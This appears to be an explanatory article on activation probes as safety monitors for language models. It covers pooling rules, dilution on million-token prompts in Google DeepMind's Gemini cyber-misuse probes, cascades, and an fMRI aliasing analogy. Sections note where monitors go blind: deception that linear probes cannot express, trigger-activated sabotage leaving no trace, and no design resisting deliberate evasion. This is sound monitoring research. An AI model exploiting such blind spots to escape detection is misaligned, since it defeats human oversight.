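# What Partial Observation of Activations Can and Cannot Reveal for Model Monitoring

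## What an activation monitor reads and what it leaves out

An activation monitor is a small program that checks a language model while it runs. It takes some of the model's activations, the numbers computed between input and answer, and passes them to one or more small classifiers called probes. If the scores cross a threshold, the monitor raises a flag. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, built probes to catch requests for help with biological weapons. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built theirs to catch conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. The main appeal of probes is that they need little extra compute. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing, while a second language model that rereads every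 conversation adds a lot.

Researchers first used probes as a diagnostic tool, to find out what a simple classifier could extract from a network and at which layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that they later turned probes into safety monitors. A researcher with a diagnostic question can try every layer and keep the best, but whoever deploys a monitor has to pick a small part of the model's internal state in advance and rely on it for every conversation. How much that part can reveal depends on how the model distributes its computation.

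### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Meta's Llama 3 family, a token covers 3.94 characters of English on average, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the running vector at each position. This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

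Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions. At every position a head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. It compares the query at the current position with the keys there and at all earlier positions, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, mixes the values in those proportions, and writes the mixture into the residual stream at the current position. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It passes the vector through a wide row of artificial neurons and adds the output back in. If h(t, ℓ) is the residual stream at token position t after layer ℓ, then

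h(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ−1) + [outputs of the attention heads] + [output of the MLP block].

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that information flows only forward through the text, so the vector at a position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. This lets the software that runs the model store the keys and values of earlier positions and reuse them for each new token.

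The activations of one run form a grid, with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. Each cell holds one residual stream vector and the components that contributed to it. Llama 3.3 70B, the model that McKenzie and colleagues monitored, has 80 layers and residual stream vectors of 8,192 numbers, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face. Each layer has 64 attention heads and an MLP block with 28,672 neurons. The stored keys and values add another 2,048 numbers per cell.

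### Probes, thresholds and errors

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and bias b on labelled examples until the score is near 1 for the cases of interest and near 0 for the rest. A probe on a vector of 8,192 numbers has 8,193 adjustable values, which is tiny compared with a 70-billion-parameter model. The probe measures only how far the activation points in the direction w, so two activations can differ in every other respect and still get the same score.

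The monitor flags a case when its score exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

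A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many of the conversations it is meant to catch when few false alarms are allowed. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. When they allowed it to flag only 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model they compared it with caught 55%. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes. Out of 100,000 conversations, the probe would then catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and raise 999 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using probes as a first filter, followed by a model that takes more compute. Cunningham and colleagues evaluate their classifiers only at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because performance in that range determines whether anyone can deploy them.

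Probes read activations without changing them. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probe accuracy measures whether information is available, which leaves open whether the model uses it. Patching and steering address that question by changing the activations. In patching, a researcher replaces an activation with one from another run, or with one built to match another input, and checks whether the output shifts accordingly. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses the second kind of replacement at a single layer and position. In steering, a researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations during a run and watches for a change in behaviour.

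### One cell in eighty thousand

When Llama 3.3 70B processes a text of 1,000 tokens, roughly a page and a half of English, the grid has one cell for each token at each layer, or 1,000 × 80 = 80,000 cells. A probe on one layer at the last token reads one cell, or 0.00125% of the grid. A probe that reads every token at one layer, as most of the designs of McKenzie and colleagues do at layer 31, covers 1,000 cells, or 1.25%. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes for sabotage and deception, includes a wider design that reads every token in a chosen window at six layers. If the window covered the whole text, this design would read 6,000 cells, or 7.5%.

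Probes that read a single cell often work because later cells summarise earlier ones. The last position can draw on every earlier position through attention, and each layer's vector carries forward most of what the layers below it added. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) shows how good this summary can be. The experiments fed six language models sequences from artificial processes that move between unseen states and emit visible symbols. The best prediction of the next symbol requires a running estimate of which unseen state the process is in. Linear probes recovered this estimate from the residual stream, explaining between 83% and 99% of its variance at the best layer, while control probes trained on shuffled estimates recovered almost nothing.

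Training shapes a model's activations to carry information that helps predict the coming tokens, which may not be the information an overseer wants. For example, a phone number in the second paragraph of a long document about tax does little to help predict the next sentence about tax. The model also doesn't have to carry the number forward, because any later position can retrieve it from the stored keys and values. A monitor that reads only the activation at the last position can't retrieve it this way, so it may miss the number.

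Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) ran a similar test in *Speculative Probing*. They hid a passage of personal information in half of a set of documents of up to 2,048 tokens and trained probes to identify which documents contained it. A probe on a single vector per document got 72% right, while two probes that could read across positions got 100%. The comparison is imperfect because the test set had only 100 documents and the single-vector probe read a different layer from one of the other two. The paper also describes that probe's input both as the last token's vector and as an average over all tokens, so the result is stronger evidence against reducing a document to one vector than against using the last token in particular. McKenzie and colleagues tested a probe on the last token alone, and it performed consistently poorly across their datasets.

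An overseer can also change what the last cell summarises by adding a question to the end of the input. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the input contains harmful biological information, then probe the question's final token. Information flows only forward, so the question leaves the original cells unchanged and adds new columns that collect what the overseer wants to know. This probe did about as well as one that scored every token and tracked a moving average of the scores, but it used an estimated 3% of the model's compute, compared with 0.1% for the moving-average probe. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that putting the question into the prompt made probes substantially more accurate, especially when labelled examples were scarce.

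### What it means to reveal something

The model's weights and the text so far, including the model's own output, determine every number in the grid. So how could an activation reveal anything that the text does not?

In the standard mathematical sense it cannot. Information theory measures what X tells about Y by mutual information, I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), the drop in uncertainty about Y once X is known. The data-processing inequality states that no computation on X can raise this quantity. Let Y be the property that the overseer cares about, X the text, A the whole grid and R the cells that the monitor reads. The model computes A from X, and the monitor selects R from A, so

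I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; A) ≥ I(Y; R).

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a model's activations hold no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does.

The inequality also does not show how much a narrow reading loses. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for almost any setting of the weights, two different prompts never produce the same final-layer vector at the last token. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no match. That one cell therefore identifies the text, and the text fixes the other 79,999 cells, so the loss is zero. A reader with unlimited computing power could reconstruct everything from that cell, but nobody has such a reader. The paper's recovery method needs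 the vectors at all positions of a layer and tries candidate tokens one position at a time. Efficient recovery from the last cell is left to future work.

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) seems to find the opposite. In a small Llama model, the estimated information in a layer's activations grew with the length of the preceding text and then levelled off. The paper takes this plateau as a sign that the layer discards or distorts the excess. Both results can be true, because two long texts may always produce different vectors even when the differences become too small for any practical method to detect.

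A useful definition therefore has to include the reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply one. Fix a family V of predictors, for instance all linear probes. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average error, measured as −log of the probability given to the right answer, that any member of V can reach when it sees X, and let H_V(Y | ∅) be the same without X. The usable information is the difference:

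I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense it contains all the information in the plain text, but a reader who cannot break the cipher can't use that information until someone decrypts the message. Similarly, a transformer's layers can turn a property spread over many words into a direction in one vector, which a linear probe can read. This is the argument for reading activations even when the text is available.

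Selecting a subset of cells, unlike computing on them, never increases the usable information, as long as the reader of the larger set can ignore some of its cells. But in practice, more cells also mean more weights to fit, and a flexible probe trained on few labelled examples can overfit. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that grows with the complexity of the probe family and shrinks with more examples.

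From here on, a set of cells "reveals" a property if a given kind of probe can predict the property better with those cells than without them.

### Why a monitor stays silent

If a deception monitor raises no flag, one reassuring explanation is that nothing in the model corresponds to an intention to deceive, so reading any of the model's activations would not reveal one.

The state may also be at a layer or token the monitor doesn't read. *GateWatch* (2026) builds probes out of a handful of logic gates. These probes trailed a competing probe by 7.64 points when they read only layer 20 at the last token. Reading all layers and tokens closed most of that gap.

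The state can also be in the cells that the monitor reads, but in a form that the probe cannot use. *GateWatch* points to a simple case: a classifier that adds up evidence cannot express "exactly one of two concepts". Let a and b be 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the monitor flag whenever ua + vb + c exceeds a threshold τ. Flagging each concept alone requires u + c > τ and v + c > τ, so u + v + 2c > 2τ. Not flagging when neither or both are present requires c ≤ τ and u + v + c ≤ τ, so u + v + 2c ≤ 2τ. No values of u, v, c and τ satisfy both conditions. A lie can have this structure, since the model either represents a statement as true and denies it, or represents it as false and asserts it. A linear probe can detect the mismatch once an MLP block has computed it and written it along its own direction, but the same probe may detect nothing one layer earlier.

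Finally, the state may be inactive in this context. A model trained to sabotage code when a certain phrase appears stores that disposition in its weights. On a text without the phrase, the activations may show no trace of it. Reading all 80,000 cells with a better probe would not help then, but running the model on other inputs might.

It is often hard to tell from a published null result why a probe failed. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to find the step at which a model's attempt at a mathematics problem went irretrievably wrong. The probe landed within two steps of the right place 46.3% of the time. A rule that used only the length of the attempt managed 46.9%, and the probe did not beat it in any of ten runs. The model may never represent which step was fatal. It may also represent this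 outside the two layers and the single position per step that the probe read, which is more plausible because an indexing error put the reading for the final step inside an earlier step in about half the attempts. The probe design may be at fault too, since an average of five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training settings. Subhnil and colleagues did not rescore their results with corrected positions, so all three explanations are still open.

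## Misuse probes in Gemini: finding a short passage in a million tokens

The reason a probe failed is easier to identify when other probes succeeded on the same activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by János Kramár, Joshua Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares probes that all read the same layer at every token of the prompt. On very long prompts, one probe missed 99% of the harmful requests and another missed none. The requests were evidently detectable in the activations, and most of the difference came from how each probe combined hundreds of thousands of token scores into one.

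### A request buried in code

The probes are meant to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They use activations from the layer halfway through the model, and only while it processes the user's input, so they don't monitor its reply. Detection is hard because defenders of computer systems ask much the same questions as attackers, and ordinary programming requests resemble both.

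Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short. To build long test prompts from short requests, they had Gemini recall public code repositories on a subject related to each request, then packed the code around the request until the prompt was close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. They put the harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository, and treated harmless coding requests similarly. The prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, so a 100-token request would make up about 0.01% of a prompt.

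### Turning 900,000 scores into one

A linear probe gives each token t a score s_t = w·h_t, where h_t is the activation at that token. The monitor needs one score for the whole prompt of n tokens, and a pooling rule supplies it. The simplest rule takes the mean:

f = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n.

Suppose a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores +10 per token and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the mean is

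(100 × 10 − 900 × 1) / 1,000 = +0.1,

which a threshold of zero would catch. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is

(100 × 10 − 899,900 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −0.999.

An entirely harmless prompt scores −1 at either length. Lowering the threshold to −0.9995 would separate the two long prompts, but only if harmless prompts had nearly identical average scores. Averages do vary less for longer prompts, but they still vary too much for this to work. If token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the mean for a prompt of n tokens is 2/√n. The passage then shifts the mean by about 17 standard errors in the short prompt and by about 0.6 in the long one.

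Last-token pooling, f = s_n, discards every score but one and relies on the model's own summary at the end of the prompt.

Cunningham and colleagues had already seen mean probes do badly on long inputs, and they proposed an exponential moving average as the remedy. It starts at e_0 = 0 and updates at each token:

e_t = αs_t + (1 − α)e_(t−1), with f = the largest e_t.

With the chosen value, α = 0.5, the latest four tokens carry 94% of the weight in the average. A brief burst of high scores therefore raises the average almost to the level of those scores, however long the prompt is. A single stray high score also raises it a good deal.

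McKenzie and colleagues introduced a smoother alternative, the maximum of rolling means. The probe averages the scores in every window of T neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average:

f = the largest value of (s_i + … + s_(i+T−1)) / T over all starting points i.

They used windows of 40 tokens, while the Gemini probes use windows of 10. If T = 1, the rule becomes a plain maximum over tokens.

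The table shows the scores these rules give a prompt of 900,000 tokens in which everything else scores −1. An ideal rule would give a high score in the middle column and a low score in the right column.

| Pooling rule | 100 neighbouring tokens at +10 | One stray token at +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.999 | −1.000 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | +10.0 | +4.5 |
| Rolling mean, 40 tokens | +10.0 | −0.7 |
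| Rolling mean, 10 tokens | +10.0 | +0.1 |
| Maximum | +10.0 | +10.0 |

Attention pooling tries to learn which tokens matter. In the Gemini version, a small neural network first turns each activation h_t into a shorter vector y_t. The probe then learns a query q, which sets a token's weight, and a value vector v, which sets its score:

a_t = exp(q·y_t) / [exp(q·y_1) + … + exp(q·y_n)],

f = a_1(v·y_1) + … + a_n(v·y_n).

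A probe with several heads does this once per head and adds the results. The weights a_t sum to one, so every other token in the prompt takes weight away from the harmful ones. For 100 harmful tokens to get half the weight in a 1,000-token prompt, their q·y must exceed that of the other 900 by ln 9, or about 2.2. In a 900,000-token prompt, the gap must be ln 8,999, or about 9.1. Training on short prompts does little to produce a gap that wide.

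The MultiMax rule removes the competition. Each head h has its own value vector v_h and keeps only its highest-scoring token:

f = the sum over heads h of the largest v_h·y_t.

A brief signal keeps its full strength under this rule, and so does a brief error.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments combines attention with rolling windows. For the window of w = 10 tokens that ends at token t, it computes

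r_t = [a_(t−9)(v·y_(t−9)) + … + a_t(v·y_t)] / [a_(t−9) + … + a_t],

and takes the largest r_t as the score. The division matters most here. A token now competes for weight with its nine neighbours only, so the gap that the probe must learn no longer depends on the length of the prompt.

These rules are cheap to run while the model reads. An attention probe can keep one running average A and one running total of weights Z per head. When a new token arrives with value v_new and weight exp(q·y_new), the probe adds the weight to Z and moves the average:

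A_new = A + β(v_new − A), where β = exp(q·y_new) / Z_new.

The probe can then discard the activation, though a rolling probe also has to store information about the last ten tokens. Dilution occurs in this update because Z only grows, so a token of ordinary weight moves the average less and less.

### Misses and false alarms on long prompts

The measured error rates follow the arithmetic closely.

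| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax, trained as an attention probe | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

Either column would be misleading on its own. The attention probe raises no false alarms because it flags almost no long prompts of any kind, and MultiMax catches every attack but also flags nearly half of the harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes raise too many alarms on long contexts, but in their own results the probes raise too few, because of dilution.

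The test sets are fairly small. There are 812 harmless long prompts listed in the study, so the selected probe's 1.23% is 10 false alarms. The miss rates of the probes trained on short prompts are all consistent with a total of 231 attacks, in which case 3.03% would be seven misses. The rates for the probe trained on long prompts fit neither total, so its test set probably differed somewhat, and its narrow lead over the selected probe is weak evidence that it is better. The gap between 87.88% and 3.03% is far too large to be due to chance.

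MultiMax raises so many false alarms because a long prompt gives it so many chances to be wrong. Suppose a probe scores a harmless token above the threshold once in a million tokens. If errors are independent, the chance that a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.9) ≈ 59%.

The observed flag rate of 43.97% corresponds to about one token in 1.6 million wrongly triggering the probe. For the probe to flag only 1% of such prompts, that rate would have to fall to about one in 90 million.

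Averaging over a window helps because a single misclassified token can no longer set off the alarm. If an alarm took two such tokens within ten of each other, and errors were still independent at one in a million, fewer than one harmless prompt in 100,000 would set it off. Real errors cluster, though. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and that deleting the word "emergency" reversed the rating. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that flagged discussions of game strategy because of single words. A code repository about network security may contain such words on line after line, and averaging over ten tokens will not remove the resulting errors.

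*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tests a related safeguard on probes that detect failures in a model's answers. The alarm sounds only after m flagged tokens in a row. This filters out isolated flags, so the threshold can be lowered without raising the false alarm rate. However, the first alarm did not come any earlier, because all m tokens must be flagged before it sounds. Reading only every tenth token would also reduce the chances of a false alarm, but it could skip the few tokens that matter.

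### Where the threshold sits

Part of MultiMax's problem is its threshold. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on short prompts, but the maximum of 900,000 scores tends to be higher than the maximum of 1,000, so a threshold that suits short prompts is too low for long ones. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) isolates this effect in a detector for malicious instructions hidden in documents, which takes the maximum score over windows of text. At a fixed threshold, its false positive rate rose from 6.4% on documents of 20 words to 30.6% on documents of 100 words. The AUROC stayed at 0.9999 or above throughout, so the threshold alone caused the increase.

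The Gemini results seem to show the same effect. To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. An earlier version of the study, whose results they also published, counted it fifty times as much. With the fifty-fold weighting, the attention-trained MultiMax probe flagged 3.82% of the harmless long prompts instead of 43.97%, and still missed only 2.16% of the attacks. The moving average flagged 4.19% and missed 4.76%. The weighting also affected which of 100 training runs they kept for each design, so the threshold may not account for the whole change. The selected probe's advantage over a plain maximum still seems real, but much smaller than the main results suggest. The selected probe beats the moving average on both kinds of error even when the moving average uses the stricter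 threshold.

The weighted sum can also hide a very large failure. Under the stricter weighting, the attention probe and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same overall error of 0.94%, but the probe missed 92.21% of the long attacks while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.42%. Averages over all lengths can hide false alarms in the same way. *TRACE* (2026) compared two detectors of harmful responses and found that, on one dataset, most of each detector's false alarms came from the longest fifth of the harmless responses. Anyone who deploys a monitor on long inputs needs to know its rates of missed attacks and false alarms on those inputs.

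### Training on long prompts

The most direct remedy is to train the probe on long prompts like those it will monitor. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.34% of the long attacks, so its formula can express the right weighting. But this training took 22 times the resources of training on short prompts. In a model with activations as large as those of Llama 3.3 70B, one layer's activations for a single 900,000-token prompt would take about 15 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The full set of training activations does not fit in the training chips' memory, so Kramár and colleagues had to build a separate system to move data in and out. The rolling attention probe gets close to the same error rates when trained only on short examples.

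They also searched for designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. It started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 variants, and arrived at maximum-like pooling without any hint. The final variant takes both the highest and the lowest value across the prompt. It missed 4.76% of the long attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 1.72%. This is weaker evidence that short training examples are enough, because the search used some long prompts to score its candidates. In resampled comparisons of overall error, the selected probe beat this variant 51% of the time.

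The selected probe may not suit a monitor that must also catch attacks spread over several turns of conversation. It missed 26.25% of these attacks, compared with 5.41% for the moving average. But the moving average also flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn security conversations, compared with 11.48% for the selected probe. None of these designs reliably protects against people who deliberately try to evade detection. Google still found probes useful enough to deploy in Gemini products, and this study informed the deployment.

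### Shorter texts favour other rules

A rule that works on inputs of 900,000 tokens may not be the best rule for much shorter ones. McKenzie and colleagues introduced rolling means but did not end up choosing them. On their conversations, which had at most 4,000 tokens, the mean, attention and softmax probes did best. (The softmax probe is an attention probe that uses each token's own score to set its weight.) They suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. A message about a medicine may become high-stakes only once the patient's age and other prescriptions are known, and a maximum over tokens cannot combine those facts.

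Kramár and colleagues found something similar on ordinary classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B, a smaller open model. When the training and test texts were of the same kind, plain attention did about as well as the AlphaEvolve design, and both did slightly better than MultiMax.

Last-token pooling did poorly in McKenzie and colleagues' tests, but the wider evidence is more mixed. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) used texts of at most 512 tokens and reported an average AUROC of 0.952 for last-token pooling, 0.885 for max pooling and 0.853 for mean pooling. In experiments by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, mean pooling did better than last-token pooling on one collection of datasets and worse on another. These differences probably depend less on text length than on whether anything leads the model to gather the relevant information at the last token.

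Length matters when the cue is local. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) studies how to detect false statements in long answers, where a single wrong date can determine the label. On Mistral-Nemo, maximum pooling beat mean pooling by 8.1 AUROC points when answers were capped at 256 tokens and by 12.1 points when they were capped at 1,024. At the higher cap, it also beat probes at fixed positions by 6.8 to 21.8 points across the three models tested.

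Appending a question, as Cunningham and colleagues did, could in principle avoid pooling. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that such a question consistently improves the detection of malicious inputs. Most of the improvement in ranking came from asking the model to classify at all, even by an empty criterion. Naming the real criterion helped at low false positive rates. Its benchmarks use chat-style prompts, and the Gemini comparison includes no probe of this kind, so it is unclear whether the approach would work on 900,000 tokens of code.

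### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

The two-stage monitor that McKenzie and colleagues recommend is a form of cascade: the probe settles the cases it can score with confidence and passes the rest to a language model. The Gemini version has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- if f ≤ τ₁, the monitor treats the prompt as harmless;
- if τ₁ < f < τ₂, a language model reads the prompt and decides;
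- if f ≥ τ₂, the monitor flags it.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, error was lowest when the probe passed on about 8% of the prompts, but a cascade could already beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its inference cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Engels argued that a language model is usually the better choice for classification, and he put low cost first among the reasons to use a probe instead. A cascade follows the same reasoning by running the cheaper probe on every prompt and the language model only on those the probe passes on.

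Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler arrangement with one threshold. Everything below it counts as harmless and everything above it goes to a large classifier. They estimate the cost as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2,

where f here stands for the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. If the probe costs 0.1% of a run of the large classifier and passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the cascade costs 5.1%. With the moving-average probe in front, they cut costs more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Some cascades even did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this happens because the two stages make different mistakes, so the probe screens out some false alarms that the large classifier would have raised.

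McKenzie and colleagues instead select uncertain cases by ranking all conversations by probe score and sending those closest to the median to a language model, then averaging the two scores. In their tests, using a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B this way on only 40% of the conversations matched its performance when run alone on all of them. But half of the conversations in their test sets are high-stakes, which puts the median near the boundary between the two classes. If only one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary conversations, and the language model would review those instead of the uncertain ones. A deployed cascade would need fixed thresholds like the ones in the Gemini study.

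The second stage also misses attacks in long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text itself, missed 6.06% of the long attacks, twice the selected probe's rate, and the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.41%. The cause could be dilution or the length of the input, and the Gemini prompts change both at once. *LongGuard* (2026) separates the two for text classifiers. One test surrounds an unsafe sample with neutral text, so its share of the input shrinks as the input grows. A control repeats the unsafe sample until it fills the same length.

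A cascade also cannot catch a harmful prompt that the probe has confidently classified as harmless. In the dilution example, the long prompt with the harmful passage scores −0.999 and a wholly harmless one scores −1. Any τ₁ low enough to send the first prompt to the language model would also send nearly every other long prompt, at 900,000 tokens each.

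## Orientation decoding from brain scans: what aliasing does to a reading

The Gemini probes read every token of a prompt. A monitor that read only every tenth token could miss short passages. It could also register a fast pattern as a slow one, an error called aliasing. Neuroscientists have argued since 2005 over whether something similar explains why orientation can be decoded from brain scans.

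### Reading every tenth token

The sampling rate is the number of readings per unit of time or distance. Half of it is the Nyquist limit. If a signal contains only frequencies below this limit, the readings determine the signal completely. A pattern above the limit gives the same readings as some slower pattern. For a pattern of frequency f and a sampling rate F, the apparent frequency is

f_alias = |f − mF|, where m is the whole number that makes the result smallest.

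Suppose a text contains a long table with nine tokens per row, and some feature of the model is active only on the first token of each row. Its frequency is 1/9 per token. A monitor that reads every tenth token has a sampling rate of 1/10 and a Nyquist limit of 1/20, which is below the feature's frequency. Each reading lands one column further along the table than the last, so the monitor finds the feature active once every 90 tokens, an apparent frequency of 1/9 − 1/10 = 1/90. If the rows had ten tokens, every reading would land in the same column, and the feature would seem to be always on or always off.

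A monitor that reads every tenth token can also miss short events. A burst of 3 tokens coincides with a reading in 3 of the 10 possible alignments, so the monitor catches it 30% of the time. With three such bursts at unrelated places, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A harmful request of 100 tokens always gets ten readings.

Engineers usually prevent aliasing by smoothing a signal before they sample it. In the nine-token table, the average over any ten neighbouring tokens is either 0.1 or 0.2, so the false slow pattern shrinks to a tenth of its size. But the same averaging reduces a 3-token burst to 30% of its strength or less, which is the dilution that weakened mean pooling. It also requires reading every token, which removes the savings from sampling.

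The sampling theorem limits what interpolation can recover from samples, but *Using slow frame rate imaging to extract fast receptive fields* points out that high frequencies are still present in them. The paper's method uses the exact time of each reading to recover fast average responses from slow brain imaging. A researcher with thousands of transcripts containing the same phrase could do something similar with readings of every tenth token. If the phrase fell at varying offsets from the readings across transcripts, combining the readings would show the average activity at each token around the phrase. A monitor that must judge a single conversation can't combine readings this way.

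Decoding accuracy can also change faster than the signal it is decoded from. *The relationship between frequency content and representational dynamics* shows that, when researchers decode a brain signal one instant at a time, the information in it varies at up to twice the signal's highest frequency. Accuracy depends on how far apart two conditions are, regardless of which is higher, so it behaves like a squared difference, and squaring a wave doubles its frequency: cos²x = (1 + cos 2x)/2. The sampling rate therefore has to be at least four times the signal's highest frequency. A smooth wave that repeats every nine tokens would need a reading at least every 2.25 tokens.

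### Lines decoded from voxels wider than the columns

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. In the primary visual cortex, or V1, neurons that respond to lines of the same orientation sit together in columns about half a millimetre wide, and in humans the full set of orientations repeats roughly every 2 mm. A standard voxel in 2005 was 3 mm wide, so voxels could resolve only patterns that repeat every 6 mm or more, and each one should have contained columns for every orientation. Researchers therefore expected voxels to respond about equally to all orientations.

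Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, nevertheless worked out which of eight orientations a person was looking at. Four people viewed striped gratings in 16-second blocks. For each orientation, the decoder computed a weighted sum of the responses of 400 voxels in V1 and the neighbouring area V2, much as a linear probe does with an activation. It then chose the orientation with the highest sum. The root-mean-square error ranged from 17.9° to 31.2° across the four people, while guessing would give 52.8°.

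*Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli from activity in human primary visual cortex* (Haynes and Rees, 2005), published in the same issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, distinguished two orientations from a single brain image. Decoding from the best single voxel was about 60% accurate, and combining 20 to 50 voxels raised accuracy to about 80%. The average response of V1 did not differ between the orientations, so the information was in the pattern across voxels.

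If every voxel gave 60% accuracy and their errors were independent, combining 11 voxels would be enough for 80%, because the signal grows with the number of voxels and the noise grows only with the square root of that number. The actual decoder needed more voxels and then stopped improving, probably because the other voxels were less informative and shared some of their noise.

Both studies favoured uneven sampling of columns as the explanation for a voxel's slight bias. A 3 mm square of cortex has room for about 36 columns. If each column had one of eight preferred tilts at random, a voxel would contain 4.5 columns of each kind on average, with a standard deviation of about 2. Real columns have a more orderly layout, so their imbalances are smaller, but small imbalances are enough for decoding. In Kamitani and Tong's simulations, perfectly regular columns gave poor decoding, while columns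 with slight random variation gave results much like the real ones.

*Imaging orientation selectivity* (Boynton, 2005) described the effect as aliasing because a coarse measurement was picking up traces of a fine structure. Boynton saw it as a way to study structures too small for the scanner to resolve, and many researchers adopted the approach.

"Aliasing" can refer to two mechanisms, and only one is plausible here. In strict aliasing, the regular 2 mm repetition would appear as a slower pattern across voxels. But blood flow blurs the signal before the scanner samples it. A Gaussian blur with standard deviation s multiplies a pattern of frequency f by exp(−2π²s²f²). If the blur is 3.5 mm wide at half its height, s is about 1.5 mm, and a pattern that repeats every 2 mm keeps about one part in 54,000 of its strength. One that repeats every 10 mm keeps 65%. *The Effect of Spatial Smoothing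 on Representational Similarity* reports that simulations by Chaimow and colleagues found strict aliasing practically impossible in fMRI. Irregularities in the columns remained a possible source of the orientation signal, because they include slower variation that can survive the blur.

### A coarse map as the rival explanation

V1 is also laid out as a map of the visual field, so neighbouring parts of the view activate neighbouring parts of the cortex. Suppose voxels respond slightly more to lines that point towards the centre of gaze. A vertical grating would then produce extra activity in voxels that cover the areas above and below the centre, and a horizontal grating in voxels that cover the left and right. Each orientation would have its own broad pattern across V1, so a decoder could tell orientations apart without any signal from the columns.

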